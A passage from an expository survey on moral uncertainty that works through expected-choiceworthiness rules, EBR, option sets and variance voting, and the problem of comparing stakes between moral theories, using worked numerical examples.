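With five people in danger, this must be at least 5, so p must be at least 4.5/9.5, or about 47 percent. The threshold rises with the number of people and falls if the right is stronger. Kaczmarek and Lloyd also consider a version of Muñoz's view that makes the right worth 100 points instead of 10.

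| People in danger | Credence needed to refuse if the right is worth 10 | Credence needed to refuse if the right is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 47.4% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 7.5% |
| 11 | Never appropriate | 10.6% |

The rescue is appropriate in every row at any credence. So if the bystander is 80 percent confident in Muñoz's view, the right is worth 10, and up to eight people need saving, she may either save them or refuse.

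The threshold is again b/(a + b). Refusing is permissible on Muñoz's view by 10 − 5 = 5 points and falls short on Singer's view by 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 points, so the threshold is 4.5/(5 + 4.5). Under EBR, a permission that contributed nothing under MEC contributes the margin by which it holds, so EBR avoids swamping by indifference whenever that margin is above zero.

EBR doesn't avoid swamping by stakes. If every strength on Singer's view were a hundred times as large, refusing would fall 450 points short, and the bystander would have to be about 99 percent confident in Muñoz's view before she could refuse. Like MEC, EBR needs a common unit for the theories it combines, and it needs one for each kind of strength. When all of an agent's theories give each act as much requiring strength as justifying strength, the two rules always agree, which is why Kaczmarek and Lloyd present EBR as a generalization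 of MEC.

EBR also seems to do better with the passerby who could save a stranger's legs only by suffering worse injuries herself. Sung conceded that Discretionary MEC, which lets agents decide how much their own interests count, would forbid the rescue. Suppose the stranger's legs supply 4 points of both strengths on every view. Her own injuries supply 6 points of requiring strength against going in on act utilitarianism but only 0.5 on Muñoz's view. With p again as her credence in Muñoz's view, she may go in if 4 ≥ 0.5p + 6(1 − p), which holds if p is at least about 36 percent. She is almost sure that going in is supererogatory, so she may do it. But if saving someone's finger is worth less than half a point, she may not give up her legs for it, even if she is certain of Muñoz's view. His view is supposed to permit that sacrifice.

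Rights can also protect permissions that have nothing to do with self-interest. For example, a donor is free to choose between charities because the money is hers, a freedom that Discretionary MEC couldn't protect. Muñoz suggests that covering such permissions is an advantage of basing prerogatives on rights, since people also seem free to refuse to do favors that would be no burden to them.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd conclude that buying the television might well be appropriate. They call donating "super-appropriate," meaning that both acts are appropriate but the requiring reasons favor donating. They think Tarsney's argument fails because it assumes that an act can be better or worse supported in only one way. How confident the woman must be depends on how strongly her permissive theory justifies keeping the money, and they don't estimate this.

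### Two simpler rules

An agent who distinguishes requiring strength from justifying strength doesn't have to use EBR. She could ignore justifying strength and choose whichever act has the highest expected requiring strength. Kaczmarek and Lloyd object with a case in which she is certain that acts A and B are both permissible and that A is supererogatory. Her requiring reasons favor A, so this rule requires her to do A even though she is certain that she may do B. Giving supererogatory acts a higher score under MEC has the same problem.

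Another rule is to minimize expected wrongfulness. A permissible act has a wrongfulness of zero, and an impermissible act's wrongfulness is the amount by which its justifying strength falls short of the strongest requiring reasons for an alternative. This rule never forbids an act that the agent is certain is permissible. But in Self Sacrifice, refusing has an expected wrongfulness of 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 and the rescue has none, so the bystander must make the sacrifice. She would have to make it even if she were 99 percent confident in Muñoz's view, because refusing would still have a higher expected wrongfulness than the rescue.

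Kaczmarek and Lloyd add a case in which the rule seems to favor the wrong act. The agent's credence is split evenly between two theories:

| | Requiring strength | Justifying strength |
|---|---|---|
| A, on theory 1 | 20 | 20 |
| B, on theory 1 | 0 | 20 |
| A, on theory 2 | 10 | 10 |
| B, on theory 2 | 11 | 11 |

Theory 1 permits both acts, with much stronger requiring reasons for A. On theory 2, A is wrong by a single point. B is never wrong, so an agent who minimizes expected wrongfulness must choose B, although A has an expected requiring strength of 15 and B has only 5.5. Under EBR, both acts are appropriate. The case is a fair objection to minimizing expected wrongfulness, because that rule ignores everything that makes one permissible act better than another.

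EBR also has the odd implication that an act can be appropriate even when the agent is certain that it is wrong. Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe a choice between D, E and F. One theory requires D, with requiring and justifying strengths of 10, and gives F no support. The other theory reverses D and F. Both give E a justifying strength of 6, which isn't enough to make it permissible. If the agent's credence is split evenly, D and F each have expected requiring and justifying strengths of 5, while E has an expected justifying strength of 6, so all three are appropriate.

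Kaczmarek and Lloyd call this somewhat surprising but reasonably plausible. Another consideration in its favor, which they don't mention, is that E has the lowest expected wrongfulness. E is certain to be wrong by 4 points, while D and F each have an even chance of being wrong by 10. Choosing E plays safe, much as Susan did when she split the drug between her two patients.

### When an improbable theory permits something terrible

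The most serious cost of EBR is that a theory the agent barely believes can make a very bad act appropriate. In Kaczmarek and Lloyd's example, she has a credence of 0.999 in theory 1 and 0.001 in theory 2, and she is choosing between J and K:

| | Requiring strength | Justifying strength |
|---|---|---|
| J, on both theories | 10 | 10 |
| K, on theory 1 | −100 | 0 |
| K, on theory 2 | −100 | 100,000 |
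| K, expected | −100 | 100 |

The negative numbers represent requiring reasons against K, which are strong on both theories. Theory 1 gives no justification for K, but theory 2 gives so much that K's expected justifying strength is 100, ten times what is needed for K to be appropriate alongside J. A credence of 0.01 percent in theory 2 would have been enough to make K appropriate.

Theory 2 could be a serious moral view. Kaczmarek and Lloyd mention a published view in population ethics on which we have requiring reason to prevent miserable lives but only justifying reason to create happy ones. On this view, creating an enormous number of happy people could justify also creating one miserable person. Someone who thinks that nothing counts in favor of creating happy people would regard that as a serious wrong with no justification.

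Their replies to the objection draw partly on the debate about fanaticism, a problem EBR shares with MEC. They point out that preventing such results might have implausible consequences elsewhere, and they suggest that the fault may lie in the agent's strange credences, not in the rule. The second reply is less convincing, since there is nothing obviously strange about giving a published theory one chance in a thousand.

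Their last reply, which is specific to EBR, is that although K is appropriate, it is also "suber-appropriate," since the requiring reasons against it are very strong. An agent who wants to do well by her own standards will therefore choose J. This makes the result milder than ordinary fanaticism, because K is only permitted, not required. But someone who already wanted to do K needs only permission. Under MEC, an improbable theory could easily override the permission to keep one's money, but not the common-sense ban on stealing. Under EBR, an improbable theory can override a prohibition by providing an extravagant justification for breaking it.

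### Choosing between sets of options

In *Moral uncertainty and permissibility*, Barry and Tomlin instead leave each act with one score and score the freedom to choose separately. They mainly criticize a rule they call minimizing expected impermissibility, which is much the same as minimizing expected wrongfulness. Like Kaczmarek and Lloyd, they think the rule demands too much.

Barry and Tomlin imagine Sue, who is already comfortable and has just received $30,000. She is 99 percent confident that she may do what she likes with it and has 1 percent credence in Singer's view that she must give it all away. She thinks that keeping it would be only a minor wrong if Singer is right. The rule still requires her to give away everything. Ted Lockhart suggested that giving everything away might be wrong too, because people have duties to themselves and their families. Barry and Tomlin reply that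 many people don't believe in duties that strict, and that such duties would in any case let Sue give away most of the money.

In a more disturbing case, Sue can visit a friend in hospital, visit a lonely stranger, or kill herself. Each visit is mildly wrong on one of her two theories. Both theories permit suicide, but only because they hold that people should control the end of their own lives. Suicide is then the only option that is certainly permissible, so the rule requires it, although Sue is sure that morality doesn't require it and leaves the choice to her.

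Barry and Tomlin compare this to two professors awarding a prize. One nominates student A. The other nominates A, B and C for work they did together, and would rather give no prize than give it to one of them alone. An administrator who saw A's name on both lists and gave A the prize would have misunderstood the second professor. A rule that collects a list of permissible acts from each theory makes the same mistake when, according to one of the theories, having the whole list to choose from is valuable.

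Their remedy is to choose a set of acts instead of a single act. The agent considers every possible set, including sets that none of her theories recommends. On each theory, the set gets one score for the acts in it and another for how well it preserves whatever freedom the theory values. She adds the two scores, multiplies the sum by her credence in the theory, and totals the results across theories. Every act in the set with the highest total is appropriate.

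In their worked example, the agent has 0.4 credence in a consequentialist theory on which only A is permissible, B is slightly wrong (−1), and C is seriously wrong (−20). Her remaining 0.6 credence is in a theory that permits all three acts and values having a choice between them.

| Set | Average score of its acts on the consequentialist theory | Score for freedom on the permissive theory | Weighted total |
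|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| A and B | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| A, B and C | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

The two scores missing from the table are both zero, because none of the acts is wrong under the permissive theory and freedom of choice has no value under the consequentialist theory. The winning set contains A and B, so the agent may do either but not C. Barry and Tomlin average the acts' scores because the agent can perform only one of the acts. If they added the scores instead, a choice among a thousand trivial wrongs at −1 each would score as badly as having to commit one atrocity at −1,000.

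The agent now has more permissible options as her credence in the permissive theory, p, rises. The three totals are −10p for A only, −0.5 − 1.5p for A and B, and −7(1 − p) for all three. She must therefore do A if p is below about 6 percent, may do A or B if p is between about 6 and 76 percent, and may do any of the three if p is higher. Under the rule Barry and Tomlin reject, she would have to do A at any credence below 1.

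They think Sue should have to give away some of the $30,000 and be free to do as she likes with the rest. This compromise is attractive, but it doesn't follow automatically from their procedure. Sue is 99 percent confident in her permissive theory, and in the three-act example that is easily enough to make every act appropriate. The compromise follows only if, on the permissive theory, losing the option of giving nothing is a very small loss and losing most of her discretion is a large one. That may be a reasonable way to value freedom, but it is an extra assumption.

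A critic might say that this approach counts freedom twice, since the value of freedom is already part of why the theory permits so many acts. Barry and Tomlin reply that under the rule they reject, the value of freedom never affects the outcome. They also argue that their own rule does not assume a controversial moral view, because a set gets credit for preserving freedom only to the extent that the agent believes theories on which freedom matters. If she believes only theories that place no value on freedom, their approach gives the same results as minimizing expected impermissibility.

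Barry and Tomlin acknowledge two other problems. The agent has to compare the wrongness of acts across theories, and also the value of sets. Ideally she could also compare wrongness with the value of sets, but they don't know whether this is possible.

Ties between sets are also awkward. Suppose D is permissible on both of two equally likely theories, while E scores −4 on one and F scores −4 on the other. The acts in the set of D and E have an average expected score of −1, as do those in the set of D and F, while the average for all three acts is −1.33. If D alone would be too restrictive and the other sets preserve freedom equally well, the two pairs tie for best. An agent who may choose either pair can in effect choose any of the three acts, even though the set of all three ranked lower. Barry and Tomlin tentatively suggest that she should pick a pair and stick to it, which they admit makes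 little practical difference.

### Whether a risk is acceptable

Public officials regularly decide whether a risk is acceptable, which is a question about permission. Van de Poel concludes that MEC is the wrong procedure for answering it, partly because moral theories may have no common scale. He also thinks that officials who impose risks on others owe them the moral reasons for the decision and an explanation of why they believe those reasons favor it on balance. A government that ordered a lockdown because a lockdown had the highest expected choiceworthiness could show people the calculation, but he thinks this would be technocratic and unconvincing.

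This objection seems too strong for simple cases. Susan could tell the human patient's family that she split the drug because the chimpanzee's life might matter just as much and half a vial was almost as good as a whole one. The objection is more persuasive when many theories support different options. In those cases it also applies to EBR and option sets, since both combine reasons with credences. Van de Poel doesn't discuss either.

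He does consider a rule that counts only permissions. The agent chooses the act that is most likely to be permissible, using this table for a government deciding on a lockdown in a pandemic:

| | Utilitarian theory (0.3) | Social justice theory (0.5) | Libertarian theory (0.2) | Probability that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | Permissible | Not permissible | Permissible | 0.5 |
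| Partial lockdown | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible | 0.3 |
| Full lockdown | Not permissible | Permissible | Not permissible | 0.5 |

A rule based on permissibility lets the government choose no lockdown or a full one, but not a compromise between them. With the scores van de Poel assigns, MEC and My Favorite Theory both favor a full lockdown, while a cautious rule that looks only at each option's worst score favors no lockdown. Van de Poel likes that officials could explain a decision based on permissibility by citing the theories that permit it. But he points out that any line a utilitarian theory draws between permissible and impermissible acts is often arbitrary.

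The rule also does nothing to protect the permissions it counts, because it requires the act most likely to be permissible. In the $500 case, donating is certain to be permissible and keeping the money has a 0.9 probability of being permissible, so the woman has to donate.

Van de Poel would prefer officials to deliberate instead of applying a formula. He treats moral theories as complementary sources of reasons, and he thinks moral uncertainty can itself be a reason to gather more information or to choose a policy that is easy to reverse. This leaves room for a person's freedom to count as one of the reasons. But he also suggests that officials imagine how each decision could turn out and try to avoid outcomes that are "unacceptable on any credible moral theory." If one credible theory is enough to rule out an outcome, the risks people may take will usually depend on the strictest one.

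## Comparing stakes between moral theories

Van de Poel's doubt about a common scale applies well beyond lockdowns, because MEC, EBR and Barry and Tomlin's option sets all add up numbers from different theories. Their results therefore depend on the size of each theory's unit, and they are arbitrary unless something fixes those units. Anything that fixes them might also show whether a swamped theory has less at stake or lost its influence only because the agent scored it in small units.

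### Why each theory has its own unit

Interval-scale scores can be derived from a theory's ranking of gambles. Suppose that, on the impartial theory, splitting the lottery money is as good as tossing a coin to decide between Malaria Consortium and the winner's family. Then splitting lies halfway between the two. If it were as good as a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the charity, it would lie nine tenths of the way from the family to the charity. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking of gambles that meets a few conditions fixes the relative sizes of all the gaps.

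But the ranking doesn't fix the unit. If the scores C represent a theory, so do the scores C*, where

C*(A) = k × C(A) + c

Here k can be any positive number and c any number. Converting Centigrade to Fahrenheit is a change of this kind, with k = 1.8 and c = 32. Changing c doesn't affect what MEC recommends, but changing k can reverse the recommendation. The table multiplies the original family theory's scores by different values of k and keeps the impartial theory's scores the same. The lottery winner still has 0.6 credence in the family theory and 0.4 in the impartial one.

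| k | Family theory's scores (charity, family) | Weighted gap for family | Weighted gap for charity | MEC recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 60 | 12 | 396 | Charity |
| 10 | 400, 600 | 120 | 396 | Charity |
| 33 | 1,320, 1,980 | 396 | 396 | Either |
| 100 | 4,000, 6,000 | 1,200 | 396 | Family |

The family theory is the same in every row, with the same ranking and the same ratios between its gaps. Makins calls this the Scale Problem. He distinguishes it from the Reference Problem, which is that two theories may not measure the same kind of thing. For example, a loss of welfare and the violation of a right might have no common measure. The Scale Problem arises even when two theories do measure the same kind of thing. Someone can be certain that hospitals should give priority to patients who are worse off, be unsure how much priority, and still have no common unit for the versions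 of this view she is considering.

Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, agree that saving two people with identical lives is exactly twice as good as saving one. But MacAskill and colleagues show that if an agent treats one such rescue as worth the same on both theories, the exchange rate between them depends on whose lives are at stake. In their example, Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. If the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length, saving one of them is worth √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If they are both 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, while the utilitarian gain is still 9, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

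Other comparisons are easy. Two versions of utilitarianism might disagree only about whether animals count, in which case saving a human seems to be worth the same on both. Susan's choice between the human and the chimpanzee relied on this assumption. People also compare moral views in ordinary conversation, as when they say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was a minor wrong but now finds it outrageous. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that some theories are comparable and others may not be, which seems right.

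### Why rescaling can't help an indifferent theory

Disputes about units make no difference to swamping by indifference, because rescaling a theory only multiplies the gap between two acts:

C*(A) − C*(B) = [k × C(A) + c] − [k × C(B) + c] = k × [C(A) − C(B)]

A gap of zero therefore stays zero. Scaling down the demanding theory's scores doesn't help either. In the $500 case, dividing them by a thousand reduces the lead for donating from 1 point to 0.001, but donating still scores higher.

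Any rule that equalizes theories by stretching them to a standard spread has to divide each theory's scores by their existing spread. An indifferent theory has a spread of zero, so the division is undefined. The best-known rules therefore make an exception for indifferent theories and leave their scores unchanged.

### Equal ranges

Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories is the oldest of these rules in the current debate. Under this rule, the agent treats the best available act in any decision as equally good according to every theory, and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the rule with two theories, each with a credence of 0.5.

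| | Theory 1 | Theory 2, original | Theory 2, rescaled | Total before rescaling | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 5 |

Before rescaling, C wins, although it is the worst option on theory 1. After rescaling, B wins because it is nearly the best on both theories. This is an attractive result. Lockhart defended the rule by comparing it to an election, where every ballot counts equally no matter how strongly the voter feels.

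Andrew Sepielli objected that the rule is arbitrary. The agent could just as well equalize the distance from the average act to the best one, or from the worst to the average. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar point about comparing people's welfare. One could set each person's worst outcome at 0 and then set either their best outcome or the sum of all their outcomes at 1. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes fixing the sum, so that each theory gets the same number of points to divide among the acts. An indifferent theory would have to divide them evenly, so it still wouldn't affect the choice.

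Lockhart's exception for indifferent theories counts all their acts as maximally right. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, keeping the $500 then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and donating scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, so the woman has to donate. Suppose she now decides that, on her permissive theory, keeping the money is better by a thousandth of a point. The rule stretches that difference to the full range, so keeping the money scores 0.9, donating scores 0.1, and she has to keep it. This tiny difference reverses the recommendation, and she isn't free to choose in either case.

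Also, when there are only two acts, every theory that ranks one above the other is assigned the same gap between them, so the rule chooses the act favored by theories that together have more of her credence. The stakes have no effect on this choice, just as under My Favorite Theory.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. With only two options, the lottery winner should help her family, because she has more credence in the family theory. Suppose she could also burn the money, which scores 0 on the impartial theory and −140 on the family theory.

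| | Impartial theory (0.4) | Family theory (0.6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Family | 0.01 | 1 | 0.604 |
| Burn the money | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burning the money is so bad on the family theory that the difference between giving to the charity and giving to her relatives now looks small, so she should give to the charity. It seems absurd that this could depend on whether she is able to burn the money.

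She could avoid this by equalizing the ranges over all conceivable acts instead of the ones available to her. But MacAskill and colleagues give the example of someone with 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives down to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, and 1 percent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family with a lie. Under equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one, so she has to tell the truth. The same would hold even if her credence in the absolutist theory were one in a hundred million.

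### Equal variance

Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed equalizing the variance of the theories' scores instead. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The agent subtracts a theory's mean from each of its scores and divides by its standard deviation. Statisticians call the results z-scores and use them to compare quantities that have no common unit. The agent then applies MEC to these z-scores. MacAskill and colleagues call the rule variance voting, and researchers have since tried it in trained AI agents.

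Variance voting is easier to defend against the charge of arbitrariness than Lockhart's rule. MacAskill and colleagues start with a uniform theory, which scores every act the same and so never affects the choice. They measure how much "say" any other theory has by the distance between its scores and the nearest uniform set of scores. With two acts, each theory is a point on a graph, the uniform theories form a diagonal line, and a theory's say is its distance from that line. Cotton-Barratt proved that, however many acts there are, this distance depends only on the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so theories have equal say only if their scores have equal variance.

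Another of their arguments for equal variance uses the idea of voting power. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know how she will divide her credence, and then becomes very slightly more confident in one theory. Her decision should improve by the same amount on average, as measured by that theory, whichever theory it is. Equal variance is again the only rule that achieves this.

These arguments don't help a theory that scores all its permitted acts equally. If the theory permits everything, it is a uniform theory and by definition has no effect on the choice. If it forbids something, variance voting can give the prohibition great weight without protecting any of the permissions.

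Suppose the woman with the $500 has ten options. Nine are honest, and the tenth is to steal from a colleague for charity. The permissive theory scores the honest options at 0 and the theft at −1. The demanding theory scores the honest options from 0 to 8 and the theft at 9. The standard deviations are:

- Permissive theory: the mean is −0.1, and the variance is (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²)/10 = 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3.
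- Demanding theory: the mean is 4.5, and the variance is 8.25, so the standard deviation is about 2.87.

The single prohibition is therefore worth 1/0.3 = 3.33 standard deviations. That is more than the demanding theory's entire range, which is 9/2.87, or about 3.13. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, four of the ten options come out like this:

| | Permissive theory (0.9) | Demanding theory (0.1) | Total |
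|---|---|---|---|
| Honest option that the demanding theory scores at 0 | 0.33 | −1.57 | 0.14 |
| Honest option that it scores at 7 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Honest option that it scores at 8 | 0.33 | 1.22 | 0.42 |
| Theft | −3.00 | 1.57 | −2.54 |

She may not steal, and this would be true as long as her credence in the permissive theory was above about 9.5 percent. Before the rescaling, the threshold was 50 percent. But only the demanding theory affects how the nine permitted acts rank, so she still has to choose the one that ranks highest on that theory.

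The prohibition also becomes stronger as the theory becomes more permissive. If a theory forbids one act out of n and scores the rest equally, the gap between the forbidden act and the others is n/√(n − 1) standard deviations.

| Number of acts | Strength of a single prohibition | Range of a demanding theory with evenly spaced scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 3.13 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 3.43 |
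| 1,000 | 31.64 | 3.46 |

If a theory permits 99 acts out of 100 and forbids only sending a slightly rude email, normalizing by variance makes the ban on the email count for nearly three times the demanding theory's whole range. If the theory permits the email too, it has no influence at all. MacAskill and colleagues prefer normalizing by variance to normalizing by range partly because it reduces the influence of theories that put almost every act into one of two categories. But it does so only if both categories contain a good share of the acts, and it increases the influence of a theory with one rare prohibition.

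These results depend on how the agent counts acts. If she can steal with either hand, she might count eleven options instead of ten, which changes the theory's variance. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by assigning each option a size, so that dividing an option in two also divides its size and leaves the variance unchanged. The strength of the prohibition depends on how much of the space of options theft takes up. It is 3.33 if theft takes up a tenth of the space and 10.05 if it takes up a hundredth. The agent needs a way to decide between such figures, and neither moral theory provides one.

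### Theories on which more is at stake

MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting only for theories that can't be compared. They don't think it shows how much is at stake, and some of their reasons count against any rule that gives every theory the same spread.

Consider again the two versions of utilitarianism that disagree about animals. Suppose a world contains 100 humans and 800 animals, and each animal is worth half a human if animals count. The world is worth 100 if animals don't count and 500 if they do. Equalizing the ranges would reduce the 500 to 100, and the humans' part of that total would fall from 100 to 20. So anyone who decided that animals mattered would also have to decide that humans mattered only a fifth as much as before.

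In another of their examples, Meursault gradually loses his moral beliefs: first that art has value, then that other people's interests give him reasons, and finally that his own happiness matters. Intuitively, he sees less and less at stake. But if every theory must have the same spread, his remaining values grow each time he gives one up, and then all value disappears when he gives up the last. The woman whose preference for keeping her money shrank to nothing was in the same position.

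They also argue that two theories can agree on every ranking and on the relative size of every gap, but still differ in how much is at stake. Suppose a woman has always given her family's welfare extra weight, but now thinks that everyone's welfare counts equally. She might conclude either that her family matters only as much as she thought strangers did, or that strangers matter as much as she thought her family did. The differences in value are larger on the second view, which MacAskill and colleagues call an amplified version of the first. They suggest that an agent who can't find the right unit for a theory should divide her credence among versions with different amplifications.

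This turns the choice of unit into an ordinary question about what to believe, but it can cause swamping within a single theory. Suppose the lottery winner gives 95 percent of her credence in the family theory to the original version and 5 percent to a version with scores a thousand times as large. The weighted gap in favor of her family is then 0.6 × (0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 20,000) = 611.4, which exceeds the gap of 396 in favor of the charity. The large version determines the result, though its overall credence is only 0.03.

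MacAskill and colleagues accept results of this kind but deny that swamping is a good reason to reject a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists did the calculations, this possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. It would have been ridiculous to conclude that destroying the planet must therefore be less bad than it seemed. MacAskill and colleagues think it is also a mistake to conclude that less is at stake on a moral theory because that theory dominates the calculation of expected choiceworthiness.

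This is a strong reply to swamping by stakes, but it helps less with permissions, because someone who believes she may keep her money doesn't usually think that keeping it and giving it away would be equally good.

### Exchange rates from the agent's own judgments

The bargaining rules discussed later need no common unit, but MEC does. Stefan Riedener has proposed a constructivist account of how to compare theories for use in MEC. On his view, the comparisons depend on the people who are uncertain. They result from ideal deliberation, governed by norms about what to believe, over what a person ought to do in light of her uncertainty. Riedener thus neither looks for the comparisons among the moral facts nor derives them from the theories' spreads.

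An exchange rate could come from a judgment about what to do. Suppose Ross's diner thinks, after careful reflection, that she should switch from the veal to the veggie wrap once her credence in Singer's theory passes t. By the threshold formula, the difference in choiceworthiness between the dishes is (1 − t)/t times as great on Singer's theory as on traditional morality. If t is 20 percent, it is four times as great. MacAskill and colleagues used similar reasoning when they estimated the stakes of Singer's view on poverty from judgments about risks to a drowning child.

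Setting the exchange rate from the agent's own judgments about cases has the advantage of not requiring any mysterious facts about how theories compare. An obvious worry is that this is circular, because the agent wanted to use MEC to work out what to do, and now she has to know what to do before she can use it. The circularity isn't always vicious, since a firm judgment about one case could fix the exchange rate for many difficult ones. But two people with different firm judgments could reach different exchange rates for the same pair of theories without either making a mistake.

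Permissions create a further problem for this method. Suppose the woman with the $500 is convinced that she may either keep or donate the money if her credence in the demanding theory is below 20 percent. No exchange rate yields that result. If the permissive theory scores the two acts equally, she must donate, and if it favors keeping the money, she must keep it whenever her credence is below the threshold.

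### Doing without theories

Jennifer Rose Carr's solution is to remove the theories. Her agent divides her credence among hypotheses about the values of acts, rather than among theories such as utilitarianism and Kantianism. One hypothesis might be that eating fish has a value of 1, and another that it has a value of −6. If all the hypotheses use the same unit, the agent can calculate an expected value without comparing theories.

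Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the problem returns when we ask how the agent could justifiably arrive at such hypotheses. He imagines a man who can't decide whether to eat fish because he doesn't know whether to side with W. D. Ross or Peter Singer. The man finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximizing the expected value of one function, and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends maximizing the expected value of another. The man now has two functions instead of two theories, but he has no reason to think that a point on Singer's function is worth the same as a point on Ross's, so he is no better off.

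Aboodi thinks the method can work for someone who builds all the hypotheses herself. His example is Inti, who has conflicting intuitions about fish. Sometimes it seems to her that animal suffering hardly matters compared with human concerns, but she suspects that this is a prejudice in favor of her own species. She first assumes that her intuition is right and, because she craves the fish, gives eating it a value of 1 and avoiding it a value of −1. She then assumes that her intuition is wrong, using the same unit. Avoiding the fish is still −1, because going without it is just as frustrating, but eating it is now −6.

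| | Intuition is right (0.5) | Intuition is wrong (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the fish | 1 | −6 | −2.5 |
| Avoid the fish | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Inti should avoid the fish, and should eat it only if she is more than about 71 percent confident in her intuition. Her comparison is justified because she used one unit for both sets of numbers. It would be equally justified if she thought of each set as a moral theory, so Aboodi concludes that the absence of theories isn't what solves the problem.

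This seems correct and suggests that people who rely on their own intuitions are in a better position than those who defer to conflicting experts. But Inti's method depends on her craving for fish. If her first intuition were that either choice is fine, and she cared equally little for both dishes, she would give both options the same value on that hypothesis. The slightest doubt about the intuition would then require her to avoid the fish.

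### How much the agent would want each act

Makins thinks that the mistake is to take the numbers from moral theories at all. Expected utility theory is a theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how people can best achieve their own ends, so its numbers measure what the agent wants. MEC borrows the formula but replaces her preferences with the scores of theories she may not even believe. He proposes that she ask how much she would want each act if a given theory were true. Her answers are suppositional desires, and she maximizes

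ED(A) = d(A|T₁) × P(T₁) + … + d(A|Tₙ) × P(Tₙ)

where d(A|T) is how desirable she finds act A on the supposition that theory T is true. Her desires may reflect a compromise between morality and self-interest, along with anything else she cares about.

All the numbers now measure one psychological quantity, so the decision-maker doesn't have to convert units between theories. She can also include moral views that don't assign numbers to actions. Makins imagines someone deciding whether to tell a friend that he sings terribly. The commandment against bearing false witness doesn't assign a number to a kind lie, but the person deciding can still consider how much they would want to be honest if the commandment were binding.

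The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that comparisons across suppositions are confused, because a supposition is a standpoint we evaluate from, not part of what we evaluate. On his view, we can compare two acts supposing utilitarianism is true, but we cannot compare one act supposing utilitarianism is true with another supposing Kantianism is true. Makins replies that we compare beliefs in this way. For example, we can sensibly ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test. He also points out that Bradley himself describes wanting to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it is raining. This seems a good answer, although it may be hard to know how much we would want something if an unfamiliar moral theory were true.

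The proposal is meant to stop swamping by letting an agent care less about a theory's stakes than the theory's scores would suggest. Kaczmarek and Lloyd's agent is 99.9 percent confident in a theory that favors option G by 110 points and 0.1 percent confident in one that favors H by almost a million. Suppose her desires match the first theory's scores. She should then choose H only if, supposing the second theory were true, she would prefer H by more than about 110,000 points on the same scale. If she finds the second theory's claims too outlandish to care that much, she should choose G. She is still sensitive to stakes, since she can want to avoid a possible atrocity much more than a possible minor wrong.

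Makins is concerned with theories that assign very large differences, but his proposal also helps with theories that assign none. The woman with the $500 might want a new television. If she supposes that donating is optional, she might prefer keeping the money by 3 points. If she supposes that she is obliged to donate, she might prefer donating by 10. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, keeping the money wins by 2.7 to 1, and would win until her credence in the demanding theory passed about 23 percent. The permissive theory now affects the result because her other desires can determine which option she prefers when both are permitted. If she would prefer to donate even when she didn't have to, donating wins.

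With any fixed set of desires, usually only one of the two acts is rational, so the rule still doesn't leave both open to her. This is less troubling than Sung's dilemma for Expanded MEC, in which the theory of rationality determined how much her interests counted and could forbid her to be generous. Under this rule, the theory requires her to be generous if that is what she wants most.

The drawback is that the rule doesn't require her to care much about morality. Suppose that, even if donating were obligatory, she would prefer it by only half a point. She could then be 80 percent confident that she was obliged to donate and still rationally keep the money, since 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 is more than 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Makins accepts this, saying that she may deserve moral criticism but isn't instrumentally irrational. His position is consistent, but many people who ask what to do when they are morally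 uncertain hope for more than advice on how to get what they want.

Makins also admits that swamping can still affect people with extreme desires, but he thinks this is acceptable because their decisions then reflect what they care about. A related objection comes from motivational internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them. This view isn't a problem if other desires can outweigh the motivation. But on a stronger version, which J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato, anyone who judges an act to be right is overwhelmingly motivated to do it. High-stakes theories would then swamp her desires too. Makins replies that someone who accepts this stronger version shouldn't be surprised or upset if a possible moral catastrophe controls her decisions.

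Conscientious people pose a harder problem. MacAskill and colleagues define a morally conscientious agent as one who prefers right acts to wrong ones and has no preference among right acts. If the woman with the $500 is such an agent, she is indifferent between keeping and donating the money, supposing both are permitted. The gap between her suppositional desires is then zero, like the gap between the permissive theory's scores in the original case, so Makins's rule requires her to donate if she has any doubt that keeping the money is permitted. The rule lets her keep the money despite such doubt only if she cares about something besides doing what is right.

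## Limiting the influence of improbable theories

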